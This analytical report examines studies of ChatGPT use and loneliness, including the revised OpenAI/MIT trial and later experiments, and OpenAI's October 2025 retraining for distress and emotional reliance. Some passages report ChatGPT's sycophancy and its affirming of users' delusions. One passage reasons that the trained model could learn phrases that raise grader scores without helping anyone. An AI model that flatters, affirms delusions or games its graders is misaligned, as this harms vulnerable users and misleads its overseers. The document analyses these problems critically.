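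Conversation type also seemed to matter. Participants who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal topics, such as the history of technology, were associated with greater dependence. This is surprising because most people would expect personal conversations to create more attachment. Perhaps people who ask ChatGPT practical questions come to rely on it for everyday decisions, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

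OpenAI and MIT highlighted the voice result in their joint announcement, writing that voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and with worse outcomes when they used it for long periods each day. They added that the engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

### The October 2025 revision

On 2 October 2025, Fang and colleagues posted a revised version of the paper, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, with a different main result. It uses the same data, from 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, but its abstract states that "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". Neither the mode nor the conversation type made a detectable difference to loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence or problematic use.

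The March headlines about voice are out of date. The trial does not show that voice is better for people than text, or that its benefits wear off with longer use. It also does not show that personal topics make people lonelier or less dependent. It still shows that people who chose to spend more time using the chatbot tended to have worse outcomes, whichever condition the researchers had assigned them.

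Fang and colleagues do not explain the change in the revised abstract. Two features of the March analysis could have produced the earlier results even if voice had no effect.

Adjusting for daily use could bias the comparison between voice and text. The researchers assigned the mode but not the minutes, and the mode may have affected how long people used the chatbot. For example, a lively voice might keep contented people talking for ten minutes, while only the most attached people would type for that long. Comparing ten-minute voice users with ten-minute text users would then mean comparing contented people with attached ones, and voice would look protective even if it had no effect. Adjusting for starting scores doesn't carry this risk for loneliness and socialization, because the researchers measured those before the chatbot could influence them.

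The other is the number of comparisons. The trial compared two voices with text and two conversation types with open-ended talk on four outcomes, which makes 16 comparisons. Checking whether each one depends on daily minutes adds 16 more. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 32 comparisons would produce between one and two "significant" results on average even if no condition had any effect. Coefficients as small as those for voice could appear this way, and they may vanish under a different but equally reasonable analysis.

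The null result doesn't rule out a slight effect. With 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, which is usually considered small (the standard deviation measures how far scores typically spread around their average). Adjusting for starting scores makes the test more sensitive, but the high dropout and the voice users who typed make it less sensitive. The trial is decent evidence that using an engaging voice for a few minutes a day does not cause large average harm within a month.

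The trial also could not have detected a severe effect on a few people. If the engaging voice drew one user in a thousand into a damaging attachment, the roughly 327 participants assigned to it would probably not have included such a person. This limitation matters because affective cues on the platform were concentrated in a small share of users.

The trial therefore doesn't support OpenAI's 2024 concern that a lifelike voice would make people more attached to the chatbot, though it tested this only at low levels of use. The only part of the March announcement's voice result that still fits the revised analysis is that the engaging voice did no worse than the other modes.

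The older interpretation persisted after the revision. In September 2026, MIT's page for the companion paper by Phang and colleagues still described the impact of voice on emotional well-being as "highly nuanced" and dependent on a user's initial state and total usage. The paper lists better well-being among voice users, at equal usage, as a finding. This finding comes from the same trial, though a reader who comes across both papers might take it as a second study in favour of voice.

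### What people and ChatGPT wrote and said

Fang and colleagues also ran OpenAI's classifiers on the messages to see whether the conditions had changed the conversations. As expected, personal conversations contained more emotional expression than non-personal ones, from both the user and the chatbot. This confirms that participants followed their instructions.

Text conversations in the trial contained more emotional content than voice conversations, the reverse of the pattern in ordinary ChatGPT use, where people choose their own mode.

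Part of the gap between text and voice in the trial may come from how the researchers counted emotional cues. They measured the share of messages with a cue, and written messages, particularly ChatGPT's, tend to be longer than spoken turns, which leaves more room for a sympathetic phrase. Privacy could also contribute, since some people will type what they wouldn't say aloud at home. The classifiers worked from words alone, so they would have counted an ordinary remark in a tender voice as neutral.

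These differences in conversation did not lead to detectable differences in how people fared. Text users had more emotional conversations than voice users but ended up no more lonely or dependent. People who discussed their private lives for a month did about as well as people who discussed history. Affective cues may still help identify attached users, as the survey answers about friendship in the platform study suggest. But the trial gives little reason to think that making a typical user's conversations more or less emotional, by itself, changes their loneliness or dependence within four weeks.

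### Which participants scored worse

Fang and colleagues also looked for personal characteristics associated with bad scores. In March, they reported that people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached ended up lonelier, and that people who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it. In the October abstract, they link trust and social attraction (seeing the chatbot as a potential friend) to higher emotional dependence and problematic use.

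Researchers can't assign trust at random, so these findings are correlations. They also arise partly because the questions overlap. Someone who sees ChatGPT as a possible friend will probably also agree that they would miss it, and both answers may express the same feeling.

One result of this sort in the March paper did involve the chatbot's design. Participants who spoke to a voice of a different gender from their own reported more loneliness and emotional dependence at the end of the trial. This finding, which journalists liked, came from an exploratory analysis, in which researchers search the data for patterns they had not set out to test. Now that the revision has removed the main results about voice, there is even less reason to rely on it until someone repeats the test.

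## Whether heavy use makes people worse off

After the October revision, the trial's main remaining result is that people who used ChatGPT more ended up worse off. The trial randomly assigned people a mode and topics but not how long they used ChatGPT, so random assignment does little to explain why. People who use it for fifteen minutes a day may differ in many ways from people who stop at five, including how their month is going.

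In the March regression by Fang and colleagues, greater daily use was associated with worse final scores on all four measures among people with the same starting scores. The coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialization, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use.

Phang and colleagues also split participants into ten groups by total time spent using ChatGPT. In the groups with the most use, socialization fell and dependence and problematic use rose, all by more than chance would explain. They did not list loneliness, the outcome that made the headlines, among these changes, so the evidence that heavy use affects it is weaker.

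The assigned conditions provide weak, indirect evidence that longer use is safe. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. If that condition made people talk for longer, and talking for longer did harm, people assigned to it should have ended up slightly worse off, but the revised analysis found no such effect. The evidence is weak because the conditions probably changed average use by only a few minutes, and an engaging voice could affect people in other ways that offset any harm.

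### Three explanations for the link

Use may do harm. Someone who talks to ChatGPT in the evening may not call a friend, or may brood on a quarrel that a friend would have told them to forget. Distress may also lead to use, because a person with nobody to call has more reason to open the app. Or something else may cause both. Someone who loses a job has more free time and fewer colleagues to talk to, so they could use ChatGPT more and see people less even if neither change caused the other. All three could happen to the same person at once.

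Adjusting for starting scores deals with part of the problem, since it compares people who were about equally lonely on the first day, but it can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week.

The questions about dependence and problematic use again overlap with the measure of use, because people who spend more time with ChatGPT will more readily agree that they use it too much or would miss it. The coefficient for dependence, the largest of the four, may therefore be among the least informative about harm.

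Critics of the trial argued in May 2025 that distress more likely led to use than the reverse. They doubted that about five minutes a day could make anyone lonely. This is a good argument about socialization, because ten extra minutes a day leave plenty of time for friends. If use did reduce social contact in the trial, it probably did so by changing people's mood or motivation rather than by taking up their time.

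The critics also called the effects too small to matter in practice. The correlation between total use and change in socialization was −0.217, so use accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people's scores changed. That is a small share, but people in the study also didn't use ChatGPT much.

### Why modelling the change does not solve the problem

The critics' main statistical complaint was that Fang and colleagues modelled final scores instead of changes in scores. The critics imagined a very lonely man who uses the chatbot a lot and whose loneliness score falls from 32 to 22. He would still be lonelier than most participants at the end, and the critics feared that the analysis would count his final score against the chatbot.

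It would not, because the model also includes his starting score. In simplified form, the model is

final = a + b × baseline + c × usage,

where c is the coefficient for use. Subtracting the baseline from both sides gives

change = a + (b − 1) × baseline + c × usage.

The coefficient c is exactly the same, and the imagined man's scores show why. Fang and colleagues' coefficient for starting loneliness was 0.877. If the average participant scored 2.2 at both the start and the end, the model would predict that someone who began at 4.0 would finish at about 3.8. He finished a full point below that, so his case would shift the estimate for heavy use towards lower loneliness.

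Researchers do get a different answer if they also drop the starting score from the right-hand side of the regression and compare how much heavy and light users changed. Phang and colleagues had already made this comparison for socialization, and the correlation of −0.217 has the same sign as the regression result.

Another reason the critics were right to doubt the adjustment is that questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. Suppose heavy users are 0.5 points lonelier than light users throughout the month, nobody changes, and a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is random error. The regression then adjusts for only 80% of the starting gap and wrongly attributes the other 0.1 points to use. Simply comparing each group's change in score avoids this error but can mislead in other ways, for example if people use the chatbot more because they are having a bad week when the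 study begins.

Imperfect measurement probably explains little of the result for socialization, because heavy and light users started out nearly alike. Unmeasured factors, such as a friendship that was already fading when the trial began, are a more serious problem, and neither version of the equation can adjust for them.

### Regression to the mean

Phang and colleagues illustrated how confusing these relationships can be with three correlations for socialization:

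| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Starting socialization and total use | −0.09 |
| Total use and change in socialization | −0.217 |
| Starting socialization and change in socialization | −0.069 |

People who began with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more, and people who used it more tended to lose social contact. It seems to follow that people who began with little contact should have lost more of it. In fact they tended to gain some, as the negative correlation in the last row indicates. (The paper's text mislabels that figure as a correlation with usage, but the explanation around it concerns the starting score.)

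The likely reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A questionnaire score reflects both a person's usual situation and passing circumstances. Some people who score very low on the first day have few friends, while others have friends who happen to be away. A month later, those whose friends were away will score higher, even if their usual situation hasn't improved. People who start with unusually high scores tend to fall back for the same reason. Phang and colleagues found this pattern in all four outcomes.

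The first two correlations are also too weak to predict the last. If use were the only link between starting socialization and later change, the expected value of the last correlation would be the product of the first two, or about +0.02. Even slight regression to the mean could outweigh that.

Heavy users started with slightly lower socialization, so regression to the mean should have raised their scores a little. Their scores fell instead, so regression to the mean can't explain why they did worse on this measure. It could explain an apparent benefit, such as very lonely people feeling better after a month with a chatbot.

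### The missing comparison group and the people who left

The trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare heavier use with lighter use but not with no use. Participants might have become less lonely anyway, because of the time of year or because they enjoyed taking part in a study. They might even have improved more without the chatbot. Phang and colleagues said they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the trial again.

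The critics had a different objection to the comparison groups. They thought a group that simply waited would not be enough, because it could not separate the effect of talking to a chatbot at all from the effect of confiding in one. Fang and colleagues compared personal conversations with open-ended ones, but people could also discuss personal matters in the open-ended ones, so the critics thought non-personal conversations were a better baseline. This is a reasonable point about conversation topics, but it doesn't apply to time spent, and the revised paper no longer reports any effect of topic.

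The trial's high dropout rate could also distort the link between use and well-being, in either direction. Suppose 200 people use the chatbot heavily and 200 lightly, and half of each group become lonelier for unrelated reasons. If half of the lonelier light users quit, 50 of the remaining 150 light users will be lonelier, or 33%, compared with 50% of the heavy users. Heavy use would look harmful even though it had no effect. If instead heavy users quit when they felt worse, heavy use would look safer than it was.

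### Later experiments

A much larger French experiment made the missing comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, the economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to AI became lonelier and more depressed than the comparison group, were less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone.

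*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the economists' analysis plan, uses almost the same equation as Fang and colleagues to model each person's final score, adjusting for their starting score. But it replaces minutes of use, which people choose, with the group to which a computer randomly assigned each person. The economists compared everyone by assigned group, whether or not people followed the instructions, so that the most willing users could not select themselves into the chatbot group.

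This is the best evidence so far that talking to a chatbot about personal matters can make people lonelier. The effect may still be slight, since a study this large can reliably detect differences too small for most people to notice. The economists planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, and 12,365 took part.

The economists had predicted that daily conversations might either help people sort out their feelings and reconnect with others, or encourage rumination (going over problems without resolving them) and replace human company. The results fit the pessimistic predictions. Fréget told Fortune that AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Participants still found the conversations pleasant on average, which suggests that a company can't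 judge whether its chatbot is good for people by asking whether they enjoyed a chat.

The experiment doesn't show that the AI itself was the cause, because people told to write about their worries every day might brood more even without a chatbot. Participants also started the daily habit because they were told to, so people who choose to talk to ChatGPT for hours may respond differently.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of British Columbia trial that controlled better for the effect of writing. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot built to act as a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The university reported in *Texting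 with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that loneliness fell only among those who texted a person, and that the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when their partner was a person. Li suggested that people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel less lonely.

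The researchers stress that they did not find that the chatbot made anyone lonelier. This doesn't contradict the French result, because with about 99 students per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is several times the smallest effect the French experiment could detect.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), however, found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that AI companions eased loneliness, including over a week of use. The time scale may explain part of the disagreement, since a conversation with a chatbot can lift someone's mood that evening without giving them more people to spend time with. The Canadian results fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by following the same people over both short and long periods.

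### Surveys and a year-long study

A longer study by the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk examined whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. They surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Their paper, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), reports evidence in both directions, but on different measures.

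When Dunn and Folk measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for companionship predicted increased loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. If chatbots seriously damaged people's social lives, the broader measure should have shown some of that damage. Dunn and Folk describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

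Repeated surveys help establish the order of events, but order alone doesn't prove cause. Someone in a failing marriage may start confiding in a chatbot months before they report feeling isolated. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers tried to address this problem by tracking major events such as breakups and moves. They could not track everything that makes people lonely.

A single survey can't establish whether heavy AI use or depression came first. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people who completed an online survey in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI every day. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, their odds of at least moderate depression were 29% higher than those of people who used it less often. Before adjustment, 32.0% of daily users and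 25.9% of the others had at least moderate depression.

Perlis and colleagues found no sign that depressive symptoms rise steadily with AI use. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, while people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error. Depressive symptoms were linked to personal use but not to use for work or school. The researchers write that their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression.

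What people use AI for may therefore matter more than how often they use it. In a survey of Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* found no link between overall use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. But using AI for writing help or programming was linked to more symptoms at least as strongly as using it for companionship, and it is hard to see why programming with AI would be more harmful than confiding in it. Deadline pressure may instead cause both the symptoms and the extra use of AI for writing and programming.

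The effect may also depend on how many other people someone has to talk to. Dunn suggested that AI companions might help isolated people, such as some older adults, more than they helped students, who have plenty of chances to meet others. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Isolated people who feel worst may be the ones who seek that support, so this finding, like the link with heavy use in OpenAI's trial, doesn't establish that using AI made people worse off.

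### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random. They could recruit people who already spend three hours a day with a chatbot and ask a random half to cut down, since they could hardly ask healthy people to start using one that much to see whether it hurts them. Perlis and colleagues cite two similar trials with social media, in which a short break slightly reduced depression and anxiety.

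Such a trial should include people who type as well as those who talk, and last at least six months. The researchers would need to measure everyone before the limit begins, count use of all chatbots in case people switch, and follow up those who drop out. They should also record behaviour such as meals eaten with others, which is less open to interpretation than a feeling of loneliness. A third group could cut down and get a human texting partner, as in the Canadian trial, to test whether the benefit depends on what replaces the chatbot.

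If people who cut down became less lonely than those who carried on, heavy use must have been doing some harm. If they became lonelier, the chatbot had been helping them. If a large trial found almost no difference, distress or outside events would better explain the link between heavy use and loneliness.

A study would need about 1,600 people per group to detect an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 2,300 per group to detect a rise in a severe outcome from 1% to 2% of people. OpenAI could recruit that many heavy users more easily than any university, and it can measure their use of ChatGPT directly instead of relying on what they remember. It would need to get their informed consent, lower the limit gradually and watch for distress, because many people in its own survey expected to be upset at losing access.

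## Defining and training the desired responses

For the October 2025 update, OpenAI staff wrote down what good and bad responses to sensitive messages look like, then trained ChatGPT's default model to produce more of the good ones. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress without first determining whether heavy use makes people lonelier.

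### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI describes a five-step process in which its staff define a type of harm, start to measure it, ask outside experts in mental health and safety to review the definitions, reduce the harm by training the model and changing the product, and then measure again.

Researchers must define undesired responses before they can count them. If a user claims to be a prophet, for example, one team might treat a curious follow-up question as harmless interest, while another might treat it as encouragement. The two teams would then report different failure rates for the same model.

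OpenAI measures harm with tests, data from real conversations and research with users, but it started doing so late. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

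OpenAI's staff draft the definitions and begin measuring before outside experts review them. The experts can still correct mistakes, but they are less likely to propose a different problem. OpenAI reports that the clinicians it consulted endorsed its choice of areas, and gives no example of a definition they changed.

The October retraining improved the default model, so by itself it did not help people who had chosen the older GPT-4o. Product changes such as break reminders can reach people whichever model they use.

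In the last step, OpenAI repeats its tests and estimates. It also included the new tests in the safety checks for its next model, GPT-5.1. No step requires OpenAI to find out whether users fare better.

### How a taxonomy guides training and grading

OpenAI's written guides, which it calls "taxonomies", each describe the features of one kind of sensitive conversation and the ideal and undesired responses to it. Someone using a guide therefore has to judge both whether a conversation is of that kind and whether the response is good enough.

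In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. A reader of the guide might first recognize a possible delusion and check whether the user seems distressed, then check that the response takes the user's feelings seriously without agreeing that the newscasters are telepathic.

OpenAI uses the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance before and after release. In its published tests, language models called graders check another model's responses against a written policy. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly.

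OpenAI has said less about how it trained the model. It may have used a grader to reward good responses. Suppose the model writes four responses to the message about newscasters. Two agree with the user, one refuses to discuss the subject, and one acknowledges the experience and gently suggests another explanation. The grader would give the last one the highest score, and training would make responses like it more likely. OpenAI may also have trained the model to imitate the ideal responses that clinicians wrote, but it has not confirmed either method.

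Using one guide for training and grading keeps the two consistent, but it can hide the guide's mistakes. If the guide gave too much credit for mentioning a crisis line, the trained model would mention crisis lines too often and the grader would score those responses highly. The model could also learn phrases that raise its scores, such as "you're not alone", without learning when they help. Human raters who don't simply apply the guide are the best protection against both problems.

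### What the clinicians did

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's clinician network, whose members have practised in 60 countries, supported this work. Each helped in one or more of these ways: writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health, analysing the model's responses from a clinical point of view, rating the safety of responses from different models, and giving general guidance.

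OpenAI does not say how many of the 170 clinicians worked on each task, so the total could include people who wrote hundreds of responses and people who commented once on the overall approach. It also does not say whether any clinicians who wrote ideal responses later rated the models. Any who did might favour a model trained to give similar answers.

Earlier in the year, physicians had helped OpenAI build custom rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, for complex conversations with many turns, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Longer conversations need their own criteria because a friendly question about a user's theory may be fine once, but twenty such questions in a row can contribute to a delusion.

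The clinicians who rated responses disagreed with each other in roughly a quarter of cases, so any guide that OpenAI trained the model to follow must include positions on some questions that professionals disagree about.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published the training data, the reward design or the full taxonomies. Outsiders don't know how many conversations OpenAI used for training, whether those conversations came from real users, or how closely they resembled the test conversations. Outsiders also can't tell how OpenAI weighed aims such as warmth and firmness against each other.

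OpenAI has not published the criteria it used in October to identify undesired responses. In March, by contrast, it released the prompts for its EmoClassifiers, which show, for example, exactly what counted as a pet name.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of this private. OpenAI notes in the Model Spec that detailed policies against revealing dangerous information can themselves contain that information. This could well apply to a guide on self-harm, but it is a poor reason to withhold the guide to emotional reliance, which would hardly help anyone do harm.

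The Model Spec is the best public substitute. OpenAI says the Spec may leave out details but is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. It also admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Four goals in the Model Spec

With the October report, OpenAI updated the Model Spec to make four "longstanding goals more explicit". The model should:

- support and respect users' relationships in the real world
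- avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress
- respond safely and empathetically to possible signs of delusion or mania
- pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide or self-harm risk

The new version is dated 27 October, more than three weeks after the retrained model launched, so people outside OpenAI could read the updated rules only after the model was already in use.

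OpenAI gives each rule in the document a level of authority. The sections "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania" and "Respect real-world ties" have the highest level, "root", which neither users nor outside developers can override. So a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can't legitimately instruct the model to talk users out of seeing their friends, even if the users would like that.

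The section on supportive conversation about mental health has the lower "user" level, so a user can change the behaviour by asking explicitly. A user who finds sympathy irritating could presumably ask for plain information instead, but no user could get the model to confirm a delusion by asking.

### Psychosis and mania

OpenAI started its mental health taxonomy with psychosis and mania because it considers them relatively common emergencies with very intense symptoms, though the taxonomy also covers isolated delusions. The company did not cover depression separately, on the grounds that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. This leaves a gap for people who are severely depressed but not suicidal.

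The central rule in the Model Spec is to affirm a person's feelings without affirming or escalating a false belief. How the model should do this depends on how distressed the person seems. When a user calmly writes that newscasters can read their thoughts, the recommended response is to say that minds can find meaning in coincidences and then ask whether the user has ever had a thought that the newscasters did not mention.

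If the user adds that the experience is stressful and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI marks the same response as having "minor issues" because it overlooks the distress. The better response expresses concern, describes the experience as a possible symptom of stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. It also gives emergency contacts in case the user feels unsafe. OpenAI's example of a violation agrees that the newscasters are watching and raises the possibility of hidden microphones and satellites.

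The document's example for mania is a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep, senses "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The model should mention the lack of sleep and the possibly impulsive decision, encourage rest, and suggest talking to a professional or a loved one, rather than praise the user's energy and list flights. A healthy but overexcited traveller might find this patronizing, but OpenAI evidently prefers that risk to helping someone act on a manic impulse.

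OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) had described a similar case, in which a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and thinks they can drive around the clock. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT might mistake this for play and reinforce the idea by asking curious questions. It wanted the model instead to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before anything else.

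#### The user who believes aircraft insert thoughts

The longer of the two sample responses in the October report answers the user who believes aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. After many messages, the user begs for help to make it stop.

ChatGPT first thanks the user for describing their feelings and acknowledges that they are scared. It then contradicts the belief directly, saying "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It offers another explanation, that people can feel targeted when they are anxious or overwhelmed. It does not argue about whether the user saw something odd in the sky. This is sensible, since the dangerous part of the belief is that aircraft can tamper with the user's thoughts, and a dispute about what they saw could go on for a long time.

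The response then lists grounding exercises for the next few minutes, such as naming five visible things and breathing slowly, to direct the user's attention to their immediate surroundings. It then returns to the feeling of being targeted, explains that a stressed brain looks for patterns, and reassures the user that this doesn't make them "crazy". Finally, it suggests talking to a mental health professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor, gives the number of the US crisis line, and asks which part feels most frightening.

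By OpenAI's own standards this is a good response, and much better than one that accepted the user's belief that someone sent the planes. Its weakest part is the referral. The belief that an outside force inserts thoughts is a classic symptom of psychosis, which OpenAI treats as an emergency, but the response attributes it to stress and suggests a doctor "if these thoughts keep scaring you". A user who took that advice literally might delay getting help. The response is also long for someone in a panic, and it ends by inviting them to keep talking to ChatGPT.

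OpenAI's published examples also differ in how firmly they contradict a delusion. In the aircraft example, ChatGPT flatly denies the belief. In the Model Spec's example of the distressed user, the recommended response says only "I can't tell you why the newscasters would be singling you out". OpenAI does not explain how the model should choose between these approaches, although a blunt denial might calm one person and convince another that ChatGPT is part of the plot.

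### Suicide and self-harm

OpenAI has worked on suicide and self-harm for longer than on the other areas. Since early 2023, it has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond with empathy. Separate classifiers block responses that break these rules, though OpenAI admitted in August that the classifiers sometimes rated content as less serious than it was.

A direct statement of intent is the clearest sign of risk. The October goals add indirect signs, such as a user's remark that everyone might be better off if the user "went away for good". An ambiguous message also counts when it comes with worrying details. In one example in the Model Spec, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item that could be dangerous to someone who is suicidal. The model should respond to the possible danger and give crisis contacts.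 OpenAI considers it a violation if the model expresses sympathy and then answers the shopping question.

The model should acknowledge the user's feelings, make clear that people and services can help, and urge them to get help immediately if danger is imminent. It should not judge, diagnose, recommend a particular medicine, pretend to know what the user is going through, or change the subject.

OpenAI wants the model to do more than refuse when a user is suicidal. It rejects three example responses: one that begins with "I am not a therapist" and gives a crisis number, one that cheerfully lists reasons to live, and one that changes the subject because the model is not "comfortable" with it. Cautious companies have long relied on the first kind of response, but it fails under OpenAI's rules, even with the right phone number, because it gives the person only a referral.

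Paying attention to indirect signs will produce false alarms. Most people who lose a job and go shopping are not suicidal, and some will find a crisis number upsetting or absurd. A false alarm usually does far less harm than a missed crisis, so it is reasonable to accept many of them. But too many may lead people to stop mentioning how they feel, because they expect any complaint to bring up a hotline.

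In August, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but break its safety rules later in a long conversation. A guide that covers only single replies would not address this problem, because the same message can come at the start of a conversation or hours into it.

### Emotional reliance

The main sign of emotional reliance is an "exclusive attachment" that harms the rest of a person's life. Liking ChatGPT or using it every day isn't enough. Someone who talks to it each evening and still sees friends would fall outside the definition, while someone who stops answering their friends' calls to talk to it would probably fall within it. The model usually can't observe a user's life outside the chat, so it has to rely on what the user tells it.

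The Model Spec allows people to treat ChatGPT as a kind of companion but prohibits relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ones. The model may not initiate greater closeness, for example by flirting. If a user admits to romantic feelings, the model may respond warmly and explain that the feelings are fine as long as they don't harm real relationships or lead the user to withdraw. It must not claim a special connection or suggest that it understands the user in a way no person could.

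When a user writes only that they feel a little lonely tonight, the recommended response offers to talk and doesn't mention friends or therapy. OpenAI evidently doesn't want ChatGPT to treat one lonely evening as a sign of dependence. In the example of a violating response to the same message, ChatGPT writes that it wishes it could hold the user.

The rules also discourage dependence on ChatGPT for decisions. If a user asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than decide for them. OpenAI had promised this change in August.

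#### The user who prefers AI to people

The other sample response in the October report answers a user who writes that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT says it is glad the user enjoys their conversations and continues, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It says people can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that text can't. It offers to be available at any time but adds that the user deserves connection with others too. It ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier or better.

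A person who prefers AI because people have rejected them could take a cold answer as another rejection, so the response opens warmly. The closing question might uncover something the user could work on, such as a fear of being judged.

Even so, parts of the response could strengthen the attachment. ChatGPT offers to be there "anytime," which no friend can match. Its closing question invites the user to list its advantages over people and gives them a reason to continue the conversation. ChatGPT recommends human company in general but suggests no practical step, such as messaging someone the user misses. OpenAI has published no data on whether responses like this lead anyone to see more people.

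### How far the March studies shaped the targets

OpenAI doesn't say which parts of its earlier work it kept in the emotional reliance taxonomy, but its October rules on real-world relationships are consistent with its March promise to update the Model Spec.

There are other similarities, though it is an inference that the March classifiers led to the later guidance. One classifier detects users who prefer the chatbot to people, as the user in OpenAI's sample conversation does. Others detect affection and desire from the chatbot, which the Model Spec now restricts.

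An exploratory analysis in the trial paper is the closest forerunner of the October targets, because both describe what a chatbot should and should not write. Fang and colleagues used a language model to check each chatbot message for 18 helpful or socially improper behaviours. The helpful ones included suggesting social activities and reminding users of the value of human connection. The improper ones included advising against professional help, and overlooking distress and not suggesting that the user contact another person.

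| March research | Closest October target or feature | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|
| Cues of attachment in messages | Responses to emotional reliance | OpenAI refers to its earlier work; the match between particular cues is an inference |
| Loneliness and socialization scores | Respect for real-world relationships | Inference from the shared subject |
| Emotional dependence scores | No exclusive or escalating closeness | Inference from the shared subject |
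| Time spent with ChatGPT | Break reminders | OpenAI's safety researchers, as reported by The New York Times |
| No measure of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Rules on delusions, mania and suicide risk | None |

The March studies can have contributed little to two of the three areas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe other influences, including the sycophantic update of April 2025 and emails from users who believed that ChatGPT had revealed mysteries of the universe to them. Most plausibly, the research helped OpenAI describe emotional reliance, while reports of people in crisis led it to add psychosis, mania and suicide.

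Even for emotional reliance, what OpenAI trained differs greatly from what the researchers measured. The trial measured how people were doing and how long they used ChatGPT, while the October targets concern the wording of individual responses. Someone could spend five hours a day writing fantasy stories with ChatGPT and lose touch with their friends, even if every response met the targets.

The trial gives a reason to doubt that better wording changes these outcomes quickly. In the revised analysis, participants in the three modes fared about equally well, even though the chatbot's wording differed between them. On average, 47% of its messages in the text condition contained an empathetic response, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Text users also got the most reminders about human connection, in about 23% of messages.

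This is weak evidence, because text and voice differ in other ways and few participants used ChatGPT heavily. It is also of little use for judging emergencies, where a single response might matter a great deal. But it means OpenAI can't assume that a model that recommends turning to friends more often will make its users less lonely.

OpenAI has announced no target for reducing heavy use. In August it wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, but that it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A company with that goal has little commercial reason to discourage daily use, although it could still try to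 reduce heavy use, since someone who cuts down from four hours a day to twenty minutes still counts as a daily user.

### Break reminders and crisis lines

Since 4 August 2025, long ChatGPT sessions have included a pop-up with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and the options "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". It is the feature most directly connected to the March findings on heavy use.

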